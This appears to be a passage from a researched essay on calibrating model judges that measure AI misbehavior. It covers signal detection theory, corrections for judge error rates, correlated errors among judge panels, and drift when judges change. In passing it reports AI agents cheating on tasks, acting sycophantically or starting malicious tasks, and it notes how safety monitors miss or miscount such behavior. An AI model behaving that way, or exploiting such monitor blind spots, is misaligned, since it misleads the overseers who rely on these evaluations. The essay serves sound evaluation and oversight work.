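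*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard formulas:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)).

Here *H* is the share of real cases that the judge flags, and *F* is the share of other outputs that it flags. The function *z* converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(97.7%) is 2. The distance *d*′ measures how well the judge tells the two kinds of output apart. Psychologists often call *d*′ sensitivity, but here "sensitivity" means only *H*. The criterion *c* is positive for a judge that needs strong evidence and negative for one that flags readily.

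The judges in this table all have a *d*′ of 2.93. The last column shows what each would record for a model that truly misbehaves in 1.2% of runs.

| Criterion *c* | Real cases flagged | Other outputs flagged | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.43 | 97% | 15% | 16% |
| 0.18 | 90% | 5% | 6% |
| 0.86 | 73% | 1% | 1.9% |

Two laboratories with equally discerning judges could therefore report rates that differ by a factor of eight.

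The wording of the instructions can shift a judge's criterion. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, asked model judges to pick the better of two answers or declare a tie. With a neutral prompt, one judge picked a winner in 25.8% of comparisons between answers built to be equally good. A stricter prompt cut this to zero, but it also cut the judge's correct choices between slightly unequal answers from 94% to 50%. These results fit a more cautious criterion, although the data can't rule out that the judge also became worse at telling answers apart.

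A judge whose *d*′ is close to zero can barely distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones, wherever its criterion is set. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four safety judges on responses from open-weight models under attack. For one judge and one attacked model, the area under the curve of hits against false alarms ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack (guessing gives 0.5). However, people labeled only responses that another automated judge had flagged. This filtering removed the obvious refusals, so the judges would probably do better on the full range of outputs. It also means the study can't measure how many harmful responses the filtering judge missed.

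### Correcting the recorded rate

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can work back to the true rate. If *π* is the true rate and *q* the recorded one, then

*q* = sensitivity × *π* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *π*).

Solving for *π* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

*π* = (*q* + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

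If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, a recorded rate of 6% implies a true rate of 0.01/0.85, or about 1.2%. More than four fifths of the flagged outputs are false alarms. A recorded rate of 5% implies a true rate of zero, and a lower recorded rate gives a negative estimate of the true rate, which can only come from chance or a wrong estimate of the judge's error rates. The bias reverses when the true rate is above one third, and this judge's recorded rate is then too low.

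*SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for models that process audio, reports error rates for a model judge of harmful outputs. People and the judge labeled the same 500 responses. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 that people considered unsafe, and also 43 of the 314 that they considered safe. Its sensitivity was therefore 98.4% and its specificity 86.3%, so it would give a perfectly safe model a harm rate of about 14%. In all 43 false alarms, the model refused and then explained the danger or suggested a legitimate alternative. Training a model to refuse in this helpful way could therefore make it look more dangerous.

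The correction is only as good as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from a calibration set that people have labeled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the error bars. With *n* test runs, *m*₁ real cases in the calibration set and *m*₀ other outputs, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

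If a judge flags a share *q* of *n* outputs, the rate of the behavior corrected for the judge's errors is *π* = (*q* + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1). When sensitivity is estimated from *m*₁ outputs known to show the behavior, and specificity from *m*₀ outputs known not to, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately [*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *π*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/*m*₀ + *π*² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/*m*₁]/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)².

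Suppose the 6% comes from 1,000 runs and the calibration set has 100 real cases and 100 non-cases. With Lee and colleagues' adjustments for small samples, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0 to 5.7%. About nine tenths of the variance comes from the estimate of specificity, so further test runs would barely narrow the interval. Raising the number of non-cases to 1,000 narrows it to between 0 and 3.6%. Lee and colleagues also derive a rule for dividing the labels between real cases and non-cases, which here gives about 11 non-cases for every real case.

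For a behavior this rare, experts could do better by skipping the judge. If they labeled 1,100 randomly chosen runs themselves and found 13 cases, the interval would be roughly 0.6% to 2%. When Lee and colleagues compared the two uses of expert time, none of the seven model judges they tried beat direct labeling on a benchmark of user preferences between chatbots, though one did on an easier benchmark. However, evaluators can reuse a calibrated judge as long as its error rates stay the same.

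A judge's accuracy may differ between the models it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports Youden's *J* (sensitivity + specificity − 1) for judges of exam answers. On biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. A *J* of zero means the judge's verdicts carry no information about whether answers are correct. Using one model's calibration for both can produce a confident conclusion that the wrong model is better. In one of Fiedler's simulations, the corrected comparison was less accurate than the uncorrected one.

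Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's overall rate without estimating its sensitivity and specificity. Experts label a random sample of the test runs, and the evaluator subtracts the judge's rate on that sample from the experts' rate, then adds the difference to the judge's rate on all runs. For example, a judge might flag 6% of 10,000 runs. If it flags 6.4% of a random sample of 500 and experts flag 1.4%, the difference is −5 percentage points and the corrected estimate is 1%. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when its verdicts do little to improve the estimate. In Fiedler's simulations, it performed much better than the Rogan-Gladen correction with a shared calibration.

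This method works only if the labeled sample resembles the runs under test. Lee and colleagues show that its estimates become biased if the true rate differs between the two, while the Rogan-Gladen correction stays valid as long as the judge's error rates don't change. A threshold design deliberately changes the true rate from level to level. The safest plan is therefore to label a random sample at every level and correct each level separately. If that requires too much labeling, the evaluator should at least compare the judge's error rates at the lowest and highest levels before using one correction for the whole curve.

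### How well judges agree with people

Many studies validate a judge by correlating its scores with human scores, but a high correlation can hide a misplaced criterion. A judge that always scored transcripts two points lower than experts would correlate perfectly with them. If a score of 7 or higher out of 10 counted as misbehavior, the judge would miss every transcript that experts scored 7 or 8. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects outputs with known labels.

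Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) use that cutoff of 7 in *Bloom*, an Anthropic tool for testing propensities. They labeled 40 transcripts of 12 behaviors by hand and compared the labels with the scores of 11 model judges. Claude Opus 4.1 matched the human labels best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and its agreement was most consistent for very low and very high scores. Forty transcripts are too few to estimate error rates for each behavior. The team had also refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and the runner-up, which probably improved those two models' results.

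In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a test of behavior under pressure, a model judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with the average scores of human raters. But the judge and the raters put a scenario in the same category (pass, borderline or fail) only 70% of the time. They agreed even less about which specific failures had occurred, scoring 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Agents are harder to judge than single replies because the harm may be spread over many steps. In the government institutes' joint exercise, two model judges disagreed with human annotators on average on about 23% and 28% of agent transcripts, according to AISI. Seah and colleagues report that the rates varied by language, from 15% to 36% for one judge and from 23% to 41% for the other. The judges were usually more lenient than people. For example, some passed an agent that had started a malicious task and then paused to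 ask a question, which people counted as partial compliance. For Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than people, so a single correction for leniency would have made those results less accurate.

Human labels are uncertain too. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), a study of mental-health chatbots, two raters had to resolve disagreements on 52 items, including 34 where they differed about severity. On one safety check, the model judge's measured miss rate was 15.4% (2 of 13 cases) under one set of labels and 5.6% (1 of 18) under the other. Raters may also apply a standard that doesn't suit the threat model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice. That definition is reasonable for measuring refusals but would overstate a model's ability to help with a weapon.

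### Why many judges may amount to two

If three judges each raised false alarms on 5% of harmless outputs and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would lower the false-alarm rate to 0.7%. If they always made the same mistakes, the rate would remain 5%.

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, found that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge on six datasets, at less than a seventh of the cost. Later studies found that judges share errors, which reduces the value of a panel just as correlation between runs reduces the value of repeats, and the same formula applies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between judges' errors on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, which makes nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1%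 of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges of chatbot answers were worth 3.51 independent ones, and using different model families or prompt styles did not eliminate the shared errors.

Adding judges to a panel soon stops helping. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, estimated that 32 judges were worth about two votes. Their panels became more diverse and slightly more accurate when they replaced one or two of the strongest judges with weaker ones that made different mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that asking one judge repeatedly also adds little when its errors are correlated.

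Most of this evidence comes from ordinary language tasks, but judges of harmful behavior also make shared mistakes. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) had three leading models grade the severity of AI agents' actions in cases with known answers. Each model gave the correct grade more than 85% of the time, and the three agreed closely. But all three gave a 4 to every case that should have received the top grade of 6, because they identified the worst single action but missed a later step that escalated it. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges were nearly unanimous about some kinds of request but consistently wrong. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports moderate to good agreement between three judges on harmful compliance, cheating on tasks and sycophancy (0.63 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect). These figures measure how similar the judges' standards are, so labeled cases are still needed to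 check whether the standards are right.

### When the judge changes

Laboratories replace their judges when better models appear, often at about the time they test a new model, so a change in the results could come from the new judge or the new model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer judges on student essays. Severity shifted in all five pairs, but not in a consistent direction.

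Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three kinds of change between versions of a judge model, each with a different remedy. If the new judge is uniformly harsher or more lenient, the evaluator can recalibrate. If it ranks outputs in a different order, adjusting the old scores cannot reproduce the new ones, and the evaluator must have it score everything again. If it has stopped distinguishing between outputs, the evaluator should not use it. Zhang and Yang found this third problem in an update of Mistral Small, which gave 93% of a set of research proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific and sensible assessment of each proposal, so someone who read only its explanations would not have noticed the problem.

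One solution is to have the old and new judges both score 48 proposals of known quality before the new judge takes over, which takes about 200 model calls. Evaluators of dangerous behavior could do the same with saved transcripts. Because the transcripts are fixed, any change in the scores beyond the usual variation between repeated scorings must come from the judge.

A judge can also become less accurate without any update. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for a loss of agreement with human policy, which may come entirely from a change in the cases being judged. A new model that refuses in a different style or a pressure test with more extreme scenarios could cause it.

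### What a reference set for judges would need

Odor laboratories accept assessors whose threshold for n-butanol falls within a set range. AI evaluators could similarly have experts grade a secret set of transcripts from harmless to severe, then accept judges whose results on those transcripts fall within a chosen range.

Evaluators can fit a response curve to the judge itself if transcripts are graded by severity. Suppose that experts grade transcripts from 0 to 5 and agree that 3 or more counts as misbehavior. The judge's threshold is the severity at which it flags half of the transcripts. A laboratory might accept only judges with a threshold between 2.5 and 3, to exclude lenient and harsh ones. It would also need to set a minimum slope, because a judge that flags half of all transcripts at random has no real threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* treats the threshold as the counterpart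 of *c* in signal detection theory and the slope as the counterpart of *d*′.

The grading scale should have no more levels than experts can reliably distinguish. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) defined nine levels of severity for factual errors, with three worked examples each, but its human rater could reliably distinguish only six. Several experts should grade each transcript independently, and the calibration set should record their disagreements. *aipsy-judge* (2026), which assesses whether chatbots' replies are psychologically safe, made a useful start with 201 replies scored by a psychologist, 24 of them for calibration, but anyone who relies on these scores adopts that one psychologist's criterion.

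The blanks, which experts agree are harmless, should include ordinary conversations and near misses, such as a refusal that explains the danger. Showing with 95% confidence that a judge's false alarm rate is below 1% takes about 300 blanks without a mistake. A judge that never flags anything would also pass every blank, so blanks are not enough on their own. Usami and colleagues tested two judges with two prompts each, using pairs of identical answers as blanks. Neither judge preferred either copy in any of 102 pairs with either prompt, but with the strict prompt both missed the target for choosing the better of two different answers.

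Evaluators should retest a judge after every change to the judge, its instructions or the kind of output it assesses. Human judges need retesting too. Some labelers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* had to pass a quiz of ten labeled examples before starting, and the researchers later reviewed 90 of their assignments. Mixing transcripts with known labels into the labelers' ordinary work would also show whether their standards had shifted.

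| Part of the scheme | Closest attempt | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Graded transcripts with expert labels | *aipsy-judge* | More than one expert, and hazardous capabilities |
| Blanks | Usami and colleagues | Transcripts of dangerous behavior |
| Retests after an update | Zhang and Yang | Harmful outputs |
| Entrance test for people | *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Graded severity and regular retests |
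| Acceptance range for judges | Usami and colleagues' pass marks | Limits on both leniency and harshness |

None of these studies combines all the parts for dangerous outputs, and none has several laboratories judge the same transcripts blind, as odor laboratories do with samples in proficiency tests.

One reference set would not cover every behavior. The Mistral judge that gave nearly all research proposals the same score could still tell good code reviews from bad ones, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges recognize violent content better than unsafe financial advice. Evaluators should therefore test a judge separately on cyberattacks, even if it has passed a test on sycophancy.

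The hardest requirement is keeping the calibration transcripts secret. The Italian odor assessors learned to pass a test that never changed, and a developer could just as easily tune a judge's instructions to transcripts it already knew. But a laboratory that uses a commercial model as its judge reveals the transcripts to that model's developer. For hazardous biology, the most severe transcripts would themselves be dangerous to circulate. An independent body could keep the transcripts, run each laboratory's judge on them, and return only the error rates. It would need its own copy of the judge, which is easy to arrange for an open-weight model but would require the developer's cooperation for a closed one.
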